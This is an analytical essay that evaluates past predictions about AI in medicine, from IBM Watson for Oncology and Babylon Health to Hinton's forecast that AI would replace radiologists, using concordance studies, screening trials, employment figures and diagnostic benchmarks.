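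About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what patient information Watson needed and which treatment it should then recommend, according to a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The literature search only supplied supporting articles, although IBM's marketing had implied that the recommendations came from analyzing the medical literature and patient data. The training also did not use earlier patients' outcomes, so Watson could not learn whether people given one drug lived longer than people given another.

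STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist said that not every decision had a trial to support it. The group still had to give each option a colour, and a user in another country would see only that colour and the articles.

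Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health business, denied that relying on one hospital created a bias: "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". That was wrong about Watson for Oncology, and IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's lead trainers at the hospital, gave a better defence, calling the bias "very unapologetic" because it reflected vast experience that doctors elsewhere lacked, especially with rare cancers. If he was right, Watson would be more useful where there were no specialists than in the large cancer centres that gave it publicity.

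### What the agreement studies measured

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured "concordance", which is how often Watson's advice matched the decisions of the hospital's own doctors. Researchers tested this by entering the details of past patients, and the results varied widely.

In 2018, Somashekhar and colleagues at Manipal Hospitals in India published one of the largest studies, and Lee and colleagues studied colon cancer at a South Korean hospital. Zhou and colleagues compared several cancers in China in 2019. Doctors at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen gave their figure to STAT but never published it.

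| Country | Cancer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 93% |
| China | Ovarian | 96% |
| China | Stomach | 12% |
| South Korea | Colon | 49% |
| Denmark | Not specified | About 33% |

The Indian study counted a match if the doctors' choice was either green or orange. Agreement was 73% at first. The hospital's doctors then reconsidered the cases where they had differed from Watson, without seeing its advice, and agreement rose to 93%. They had good reason to do this, since some of the original decisions were up to two years old and treatments had changed. But they didn't reconsider the cases where they had agreed with Watson, so the review could hardly have lowered the figure.

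Local practice explains part of the variation. The Danish doctors complained that Watson relied too heavily on American studies, and their hospital decided not to buy it. A hospital in Thailand followed Japanese rather than American guidelines for stomach cancer. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM replied that hospitals could adapt the product to local practice, but some doctors in Thailand saw little point in training Watson to recommend treatments they already used.

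High agreement is also hard to interpret. If Watson and a hospital agree on 93 of 100 patients, the advice changes nothing for those 93, except perhaps the time the doctors spend or their confidence. Any improvement in treatment has to come from the other seven, and an agreement study does not show whether Watson or the doctors were right about them. Low agreement is hard to interpret too, because good doctors often disagree with each other. In the MYCIN study, outside experts found only 55.5% of the Stanford specialists' prescriptions acceptable. Without a similar figure for Danish doctors judging each other, the 33% agreement shows that Watson did not suit the hospital, but not that its advice was bad.

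IBM could have learned more by following the design of the MYCIN study: mixing Watson's recommendations with those of doctors from several countries and asking experts to rate them without knowing the source. This would have tested the quality of the advice, though not its effect on patients.

### The MD Anderson project

IBM's most famous failure in medicine was a separate product, MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson, a large University of Texas cancer hospital in Houston, began working on the system with IBM in 2012. The partners announced it in October 2013 as part of the hospital's mission to eradicate cancer. MD Anderson stopped the project in late 2016.

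The university's auditors put the cost at $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. MIT Technology Review reports that IBM received $39 million of this, under a contract originally worth $2.4 million. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the auditors found the project had bypassed the university's purchasing rules. The project also switched its target from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, according to a Forbes report quoted by Best Practice AI. Meanwhile, MD Anderson replaced its medical records software, and the advisor did not work with the new system.

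The audit is good evidence that the adoption claim failed, since the hospital spent the money and never used the product beyond pilots. The auditors were examining purchasing and explicitly declined to judge the science, so their findings are weak evidence about the quality of the software. IBM told Forbes that the advisor had agreed with experts 90% of the time and that MD Anderson could probably have put it into use. MIT Technology Review also mainly blamed how the hospital had managed and funded the project.

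Lynda Chin, who led the project, also described technical obstacles. She told STAT that getting a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because doctors' notes are full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand. She also said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to find the patterns that would improve treatment. Her account is compatible with the auditors', since poor management could have wasted money on a product that was also hard to build.

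### Unsafe advice and the end of the product

In July 2018 STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology. In the best-known example, Watson suggested treating a lung cancer patient who was bleeding severely with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. According to the documents, the problem was Watson's training, which had relied on a small number of invented patients, although IBM had told customers that the recommendations drew on data from real ones. STAT and Healthcare Dive reported that a doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases."

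Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the bleeding patient was hypothetical and part of the testing. IBM said that it had released 11 software updates in a year in response to feedback, and that Watson had supported the care of 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. No report showed that the advice had harmed anyone. Because tests are meant to find bad recommendations, the example alone is weaker evidence against Watson than the headlines suggested. The more serious problem is that hospitals were already using the product when IBM's own staff described such advice.

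By September 2017 no independent study had examined whether Watson for Oncology helped patients, and IBM had run no clinical trial. Norden defended the lack of a trial by pointing out that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak, because almost everybody who jumps without a parachute dies, while a cancer patient without Watson still gets a doctor's treatment plan. The South Korean investor Yoon Sup Choi suggested that IBM had a commercial reason not to run a trial, since regulators did not require one, hospitals were already buying the product, and IBM had much more to lose from a bad result than to gain from a good one.

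A Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists was the most promising place for a trial. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to the manager of a Thai hospital's Watson programme, whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital. Patients there may well have received better treatment than generalists would have chosen alone. Researchers could have introduced Watson at similar hospitals in random order and compared how long patients lived, but none did. Doctors in India, Taiwan and South Korea also reported that Watson saved them time or gave patients useful information. These benefits are plausible, but most of the people who reported them worked for hospitals that had bought the product.

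IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell most of its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. IBM had paid about $3.6 billion for Truven and Merge, two of the companies it bought to build that business.

The prediction that Watson would become a routine part of cancer care therefore failed. Even IBM's figure of 230 hospitals was a tiny share of the world's total, and in 2017 only two US hospitals had adopted the product. Any promise that it would improve patients' results by then also lacked support, since no study had shown an improvement. It is still unknown whether patients treated with Watson's advice did better, worse or the same, and the sale doesn't settle the question, because a product can lose money and still help people.

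Outsiders misjudged Watson too. In June 2017, MIT Technology Review still wrote that IBM's health business would probably be a leader in medical AI. In the same article, the investor Stephen Kraus said he expected Watson to make a difference eventually but warned that "it might not be happening in five years". His warning can't be scored because he said only that this "might" happen, but it was good advice.

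### Babylon Health and the doctors' exam

Babylon Health, a British company, offered video appointments and a symptom-checking app. At a London event in June 2018, it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those trainee general practitioners must answer to qualify. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. Babylon concluded that its software could give health advice on a par with doctors.

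The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, objected that Babylon had used revision questions, which do not necessarily match the range or standard of the real exam. Choosing answers to written questions also leaves out much of a doctor's job, such as getting a worried patient to mention the important symptom. Current systems based on language models can question a patient in ordinary sentences, but an exam score alone would not show how well they do it.

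In a second test, Babylon compared its software with seven doctors on 100 invented patients. The software identified the condition in 80% of cases, while the doctors' scores ranged from 64% to 94%. In The Lancet, Fraser, Coiera and Wong pointed out that doctors, rather than members of the public, had entered the symptoms into the software. They added that one unusually weak doctor could have lowered the human average, and that the researchers had not checked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the software would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the software might do much worse. Babylon's researchers had also written that larger studies in real conditions were necessary.

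Babylon's claim to match doctors is best marked as unproven. It held for a small set of written cases, but the company never established it for the people who used the app. Babylon listed in New York in October 2021 at a value of about $4.2 billion. It collapsed in August 2023, and its British business was sold for about £500,000. Its heavy losses came largely from contracts to provide medical care in the United States, so its collapse, like its earlier stock market value, is poor evidence of how accurate its software was.

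## Predictions that AI would outperform and replace radiologists

Diagnostic programs of earlier decades required someone to type in the patient's details. Deep learning removed that step for X-rays and scans because a network can process the image directly. By 2016 such networks had become very good at recognizing objects in photographs, and several prominent forecasters expected radiologists to be among the first doctors affected.

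### What Hinton said, and when

Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The New Republic quotes this hedge, but many retellings leave it out. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

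The date of Hinton's remark matters because of its ten-year hedge. Creative Destruction Lab, the Toronto start-up programme that organized the conference, dates it to 27 October 2016 and lists Hinton as a panellist. Jurvetson, who moderated the panel, posted notes on it that day in *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning* (2016), but they don't mention radiology. An attendee's account published by Synced, *Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov Panel Summary* (2017), does include the remark. Data Skeptic also places the quotation, with the ten-year hedge, at that conference.

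Hinton had probably said this before. The attendee called it a joke that he frequently made, and Hinton remembers saying it in a lecture at a hospital. If that lecture came first, his deadline would be earlier. He had until 27 October 2026 by the later end of his range, the end used for every optimist.

| Part of the remark | Kind | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | Capability | Failed for medical images in general, true for some tasks |
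| Radiologists are over the cliff edge | Employment | Failed |
| "Stop training radiologists now" | Advice | No score |

The employment claim is the least explicit of these, since Hinton gave no number. His coyote comparison implied job losses, and the attendee understood him to mean that the jobs would be gone within five years. The fairest reading is the weaker claim that there would be fewer radiologists.

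### Jobs in the United States

> On 27 October 2026, fewer radiologists were working in the United States than ten years earlier.

This criterion is generous to Hinton, because a fall of 1% would satisfy it, but the claim still failed. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years. The other figures below come from that article, Gans, and Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

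| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Training places | 1,208 in 2025, a record and 4% more than in 2024 |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Advertised jobs | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
| Projected supply | 26% more radiologists in 30 years |

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Gans quotes a pay rise of more than 48% since 2015, but US consumer prices rose by about a third over roughly the same period, so the real rise was closer to 10%. The vacancy count comes from a recruiting platform. The projection comes from the American College of Radiology, which represents the profession, and it forecasts the supply of radiologists rather than hospitals' demand for them. Still, the measures are consistent, and none suggests that the profession is in decline.

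Journalists often cite the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which has increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton spoke in 2016, from about 260 radiologists to 400. The national figure is a much better guide, because a famous hospital can grow by attracting patients and doctors from elsewhere.

### The Chinese company that cut 240 radiologists

At iKang, a Chinese company that sells health check-ups, AI did reduce the number of radiologists. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how the company went from about 400 radiologists to 160 while still reading up to 8 million images a year.

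Each of iKang's 150 or so branches used to have two or three radiologists, who read that branch's scans. The company began testing AI in 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025. Now a branch uploads each scan, software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist checks the marks, reads the rest of the image and decides. iKang estimates that this halved reading time. The company then moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres, so the same specialists now read scans from small and large cities.

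iKang chose whom to keep by ability, error rate, reliability and seniority, among other things, and those who stayed tended to be the more experienced. It raised their basic pay and added bonuses for extra reading, with penalties for errors. Gong and colleagues report fewer missed diagnoses and about half as many complaints, though complaints were rare to begin with.

These figures come mostly from the company itself and aren't compared with those of a similar company without AI. Halving the reading time would let 200 people do the work of 400, so some of the cut must also have come from the reorganization. The other 40 posts probably went because radiologists spend less time waiting for scans in regional centres than in two-person branches, or because bonuses led people to read more scans. iKang could perhaps have pooled its radiologists without AI, but Gong and colleagues say the time saved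 made centralization possible.

The case disproves the common reply that radiologists never lose their jobs to AI, but it doesn't vindicate Hinton's employment claim, which was about the whole profession.

### Whether software reads images better

The capability claim needs a more careful criterion:

> By 27 October 2026, published tests had shown that a deep-learning system read the ordinary range of medical images more accurately than typical radiologists. The tests used scans from hospitals that had not supplied the system's training data.

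The criterion leaves out the rest of a radiologist's job because Hinton's argument was about learning from examples, which suits images. It requires software to handle the ordinary range of images because software that finds only broken wrists, however well, would not justify ending radiologist training. Before the deadline, a commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, an online forum discussion, proposed a tougher test, that radiologists should be completely replaceable by November 2026 except where the law requires a doctor. Writing down a test in advance was good practice, but Hinton did not claim that much.

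The best evidence from real patients comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice in much of Europe. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious spots. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

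Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false positives. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common, but chance could easily explain that difference.

Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Before the next round, another 82 cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The groups were almost equal in size, so AI led to 76 more detections but prevented at most 11 of these interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so extra detections may have been dangerous tumours that would have surfaced years later, and others may have been harmless. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists find more cancer in less time with AI, but much weaker evidence that fewer women will die of cancer as a result.

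It also doesn't test whether AI alone beats radiologists, because a radiologist read every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that comes closer. Researchers ran software on 30,724 stored examinations and worked out what would have happened if radiologists had seen only the riskier ones. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many cancers the software would catch that radiologists overlook.

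#### A general model for abdominal scans

Mammography involves one kind of image and one main question, whether the patient has breast cancer. Science published a much broader test of AI, *RADAR*, on 18 September 2026, 39 days before Hinton's deadline. *RADAR* describes a model for abdominal CT scans developed by DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, and its hospital partners. The model looks for 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures. Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 examinations and the radiologists' reports on them, so nobody had to outline tumours by hand. It learned to locate each organ and match it to the relevant part of the report.

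According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), the model and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. On average, the model did better than 23 of the radiologists (all 15 junior ones and eight of the 11 senior ones). When the radiologists worked with the model, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they spent 30.7% less time on each case.

This is a big advance on January 2025, when *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* reported a similar comparison on 100 patients. In that comparison, another general CT model was noticeably worse than three radiologists overall and matched them only on some conditions, such as an enlarged spleen.

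But RADAR's contest left out part of the work of reading a scan. The model answered yes or no for each finding separately, whereas a radiologist who sees a lump in the liver also has to decide what it is. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi et al., 2026) tested this in November on 517 patients from a hospital that had not supplied RADAR's training data. Each patient had one of four kinds of liver tumour, and the kind with the highest score counted as the model's diagnosis.

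RADAR was right 54.4% of the time. Always answering "metastasis", the most common kind of tumour, would have been right 42% of the time. Worse, the model labelled 31% of the malignant tumours as haemangiomas, harmless growths of blood vessels. A patient with that label might wait too long for treatment. On a second, smaller set of scans, the model was right 72% of the time and mislabelled eight of 47 malignant tumours.

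The model had learned more than these answers suggest. Its developers had not designed its scores to be compared with one another. Without changing the model, Yamagishi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its internal measurements, using four scans per patient taken at different moments. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the classifier mislabelled only 1% of malignant tumours as haemangiomas. The researchers did not give the same scans to radiologists, so their study shows a gap in RADAR's contest but not that radiologists would have done better.

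#### The wider evidence

Results for other kinds of images are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, 18 of them about software for specific tasks. Used alone, this software was good at finding fractures and certain chest problems, but less good with subtle findings or poor images. It improved radiologists' performance more consistently than it beat them. In the other three studies, generative models performed worse than specialists on complex tasks.

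The review's search ended in April 2026, before *RADAR* appeared, and a filter in one database may have removed relevant studies. Research on generative models also goes out of date quickly. In *ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information* (2024), a version of ChatGPT that looked at the images diagnosed 8% of 106 bone, joint and muscle cases correctly, compared with 41% for a trainee and 53% for a qualified radiologist. A version that worked from text got 43%, so the main weakness then was interpreting images. Those models are several generations old, and their scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

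On this evidence, the five-year version of Hinton's capability claim clearly failed, and the ten-year version failed by much less. Software had beaten most radiologists in a test on one broad kind of scan, abdominal CT, but there was no comparable result across X-rays, MRI and ultrasound. Someone who considers abdominal CT broad enough could reasonably judge that the ten-year version came true a little over five weeks before its deadline.

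### What following the advice would have done

Training a US radiologist takes five or six years after medical school. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting trainees after October 2016, the first missing class would have been due to finish in about 2022. By late 2026, the country would have lost about five classes of at most about 1,200 doctors each, or up to 6,000 radiologists, at a time when employers were already advertising more than 7,000 jobs.

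If Hinton had been right and hospitals had ignored his advice to stop training radiologists, some thousands of young doctors would have had to change specialty. That would have been expensive and unpleasant for them, but patients would still have had somebody to read their scans. Following the advice would have done more harm if he was wrong, because it could have left too few radiologists. So the advice was poor even for someone who thought the prediction had a good chance of coming true.

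Training programmes ignored it and offered a record number of places, but some individuals may have followed it. The doctor who wrote about Hinton in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hype might still discourage medical students and worsen the shortage.

### Other forecasts about radiologists

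Four weeks before Hinton's panel, the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel published *Predicting the Future* (2016) in the New England Journal of Medicine. They predicted that machine-learning algorithms that forecast how patients will fare would come into use within five years, though proving that they worked would take several years more. They expected software to displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists in "years, not decades". They thought help with diagnosis in general would come more slowly, partly because doctors lack a clear standard for a correct diagnosis of many diseases.

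The five-year forecast came true if a warning about the next few hours counts as a forecast of how a patient will fare, since hundreds of US hospitals were running the Epic Sepsis Model by 2021. The model's poor accuracy also justified the caution about proof. The forecast about radiologists failed if "years, not decades" means ten years at most, since radiologists still do most of their old work, but it stays open until 2036 if the phrase means anything under twenty. Obermeyer and Emanuel's claim that algorithms could already stand in for the second radiologist who reads a mammogram has held up very well, as the Swedish trial later let software do nearly that for most women.

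Their article was more informative than Hinton's remark because they separated the uses. But they also expected machines to be more accurate than radiologists "soon", without giving a date.

On 27 November 2016, radiologist Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told the profession's largest annual meeting that AI would augment radiologists rather than make them obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). In a 2019 editorial, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz answered no, but predicted that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't.

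Neither man set a deadline, so neither prediction is scored, although both seem wiser than Hinton's today. Dreyer's accurately describes the US in 2026. Langlotz's is harder to support. The US has thousands of unfilled radiology jobs, so a radiologist who avoids AI can probably still find work there. Radiologists did lose their jobs at iKang, but the company chose whom to keep based on skill and a good record, and everyone who stayed used the same software. Experienced radiologists with AI replaced less experienced ones, which differs from what Langlotz described.

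Gans and his co-authors studied what radiologists do before writing their book *Prediction Machines*. They concluded that people would keep five roles in medical imaging "at least in the short and medium term", including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. That has held so far, but the time frame is too vague to score. The investor Vinod Khosla made a more precise prediction, which comes due in June 2029. In June 2019, he told another Creative Destruction Lab audience that anyone still practising radiology in ten years "will be killing patients every day" (Dworetzky, 2019).

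### Why the jobs did not disappear

Commentators give four main reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists: the software was too narrow, rules and liability held it back, demand for scans grew, and radiologists do much besides reading images.

The narrowness of AI tools explains most of what happened up to about 2025. According to the article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes, most radiology software looked for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Such tools save little time, and even Rad AI, whose software drafts report conclusions for radiologists, aims to save slightly less than an hour per shift. RADAR suggests that AI tools are becoming less narrow, so their past narrowness is a poor reason to expect the next ten years to resemble the last ten.

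Regulation and liability explain why software doesn't read scans alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once. Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that radiologists are also needed to evaluate the software's decisions, because even software that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a human would not.

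However, requiring a doctor to read every scan does not protect radiologists' jobs. If each doctor can read twice as many scans, half as many doctors can read the same number. A radiologist still reads every scan at iKang, and local rules kept some radiologists at the branches, but the company employs 60% fewer of them.

Demand and radiologists' other work complete the explanation. US radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures from the Journal of the American College of Radiology that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The number of radiologists hospitals need is roughly proportional to the number of scans times the working time per scan. The table shows how this need would change if AI halved the time spent reading images, as iKang estimates, and radiologists' other work grew in proportion to the number of scans.

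| | Same number of scans | 25% more scans |
|---|---|---|
| Reading is a third of the job | 17% fewer radiologists | 4% more |
| Reading is the whole job | 50% fewer | 38% fewer |

US hospitals are closest to the top right, and iKang is closest to the bottom left. iKang's radiologists mostly read images, while general physicians wrote the final reports. Most of its customers came through employers who buy a yearly check-up for each worker, so faster reading didn't bring in more scans. In this example, rising demand and radiologists' other work are together just enough to protect jobs, but neither is enough alone.

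The real US saving has probably been much smaller than half, which would help explain why the country is short of radiologists. With the 30.7% saving from the RADAR experiment, the table's top right cell would show 12% more radiologists. But if software took over nearly all reading, it would show 17% fewer, unless the number of scans rose by half.

It is unclear how much of the extra demand AI has caused. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so doctors would have ordered more scans even without AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster.

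Beginners' jobs may be most at risk, if AI takes over the simple scans on which they learn. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warn that AI "may be eliminating the way in" to the occupation. They run training programs, so they have an interest in the argument, and their own figures concern the technologists who take the images. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 too few of these technologists. The iKang cuts are better evidence that beginners' jobs are at risk.

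### Hinton's own account

In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In another conversation he said he was off by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Tripling his original five-year forecast moves the date to about 2031.

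Hinton was franker in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called his forecast "a bad prediction." He said he had not realized that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist because he didn't much like people, and who only interpreted scans. That job resembled the ones at iKang, where the prediction came closest to coming true.

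His memory of the remark is less reliable than his explanation of it. He said he had thought of it as a lecture at a hospital, not a public statement, but he made it on a conference stage, and Gans links to the video. He also recalled predicting that radiologists would not be reading scans at all after about five years. That is a stronger claim than the one he made in 2016, which is the one scored here.

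His claim was bold because of its date, which was wrong. He was right about the direction of capability. Software reads images far better than it did in 2016, and the Swedish trial and RADAR are the kind of results he expected. But few people in 2016 thought the software would get worse, so he deserves little credit for predicting that it would improve.

The predicted direction of employment was also wrong, at least in the US. Hinton still believes that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, and that radiologists will be consulted on a few very tricky ones and continue to discuss treatment with patients. Asked whether there would then be more or fewer radiologists than today, he replied, "I don't know for sure."

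## Predictions about doctors' work, cost savings and lives saved

Hinton's forecast concerned one specialty, whose jobs are counted every year. Other forecasters predicted, for medicine as a whole, how much of doctors' work machines would take over, how much money they would save and how many deaths they would prevent. Most of these predictions are harder to score, because the forecaster gave no deadline or nobody measures the result.

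### Khosla's 80%

In the summer of 2012, Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and an investor in digital health companies, told a conference in San Francisco that technology would replace 80% of doctors, according to Liu (2012), in *Vinod Khosla*. Liu, a primary care doctor, was in the audience.

Other reports worded Khosla's claim differently. *Vinod Khosla bets big on big data* (Lev-Ram, 2013) also gives the figure as 80% of doctors, but adds "someday". Citeline's *Machines Can Replace 80% Of What Doctors Do* applies the figure to a typical doctor's functions and says this could possibly happen "in the near future". MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014) gives no percentage and summarizes his view as "most doctors will be out of a job".

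In the Fortune essay *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, Vinod Khosla wrote, "Eventually, computers will replace 80% of what doctors do and amplify their capabilities." He added that "eventually, we'll need fewer doctors", though he did not expect machines to replace them entirely.

Replacing 80% of doctors' work would mean replacing 80% of doctors only if the amount of care stayed the same. Khosla expected it to grow because cheaper care would reach people who now go without. If patients needed twice as much of the work that only doctors can do, hospitals and clinics would keep 40% of their doctors instead of 20%. He also wanted doctors to spend the time they saved talking to patients, which would keep more of them employed.

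The 80% claim cannot be decided because it includes the word "eventually". New India Abroad's *Indian-origin billionaire Khosla's AI forecast nears reality* reports that Khosla nevertheless listed it among his largely successful forecasts, citing studies of AI in diagnosis and empathy. Those studies support a claim about what AI can do, but they don't show that software has taken over 80% of anyone's job. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 British general practitioners (family doctors) in January 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, and found that 48% did not use generative AI in their clinical work.

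Khosla was more cautious in the essay than its title suggests. He warned readers not to expect excellent diagnostic systems overnight, and thought that perhaps 90% of the innovators who tried to change medicine would fail, as Watson for Oncology and Babylon did. His only dated forecast in this area, about radiologists, comes due in 2029.

### What British doctors thought machines would never do

A June 2018 survey of GPs is valuable because it recorded sceptics' doubts in a form that can be checked, which is rare. For *Computerization and the future of primary care*, Blease, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) invited 1,474 randomly chosen GPs to take part, and 720 answered. The survey asked whether future technology would be able to "fully replace and not merely aid" doctors in six tasks, doing each at least as well as the average GP. GPs who thought it would then estimated how soon.

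| Task | Replacement unlikely | Replacement within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic care | 94% | 2% |
| Diagnosis | 68% | 11% |
| Referral to other professionals | 62% | 22% |
| Personal treatment plans | 61% | 22% |
| Prognosis | 47% | 26% |
| Documentation | 20% | 64% |

Both columns give shares of all 720 GPs. (The survey's abstract gives too low a count for documentation, because it leaves out the 197 GPs who expected replacement within four years.)

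The ten-year forecasts run until June 2028, but the 197 optimists about documentation were wrong by June 2022, when no software could write a GP's records without help. The sceptics' answers have no deadline, so they are left out of any hit rate, but they can still be compared with what happened over eight years.

One sceptical forecast with a date came from the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. In 2013 they put the risk that computers would take over the work of physicians and surgeons at under 1%, in a study that looked ahead "a decade or two". This had not happened by 2023, so they were right over the shorter period, though that is the easier test for a sceptic and few people would have disagreed with them.

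#### Diagnosis

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system has language models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and check each other. Step by step, the panel asks questions and orders tests, weighing what each test is likely to reveal against its price, until it settles on a diagnosis.

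The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Generalist doctors got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On cases from American emergency departments, which are more typical, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

This comparison is fairer than Microsoft's first one. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the doctors' rate. As The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out, those 21 doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Giving doctors their usual references cut the system's advantage from about four times to 2.3 times,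 and using more ordinary cases cut it to 1.7 times, which is still large.

The simulation left out physical examinations and the work of drawing symptoms out of patients. The doctors were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle cases this hard, an objection that 박 credits to TechCrunch. The journal also chooses cases because they are unusual, so they are a poor test of whether a system can recognize when a tired patient isn't ill. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

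The task in the 2018 survey was to "analyze patient information to reach diagnoses", and the standard was the average GP, which is close to what Microsoft tested. The 68% who doubted that machines would ever manage it now look wrong about the analysis itself, and the minority who expected it within ten years look nearly right. But "fully replace" is a stronger condition, and no study has yet shown that a machine meets it with the mix of patients a GP sees.

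#### History-taking and empathy

The survey did not list history-taking, the questions a doctor asks at the start of a consultation, as a separate task, but diagnosis depends on it. Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested a Google system called AMIE against 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed their answers to either the system or a doctor, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists who read the conversations rated it higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. But typing suited the language model and put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they could not observe things they normally would, such as how a patient walks. Actors with a script also give clearer answers than ill people.

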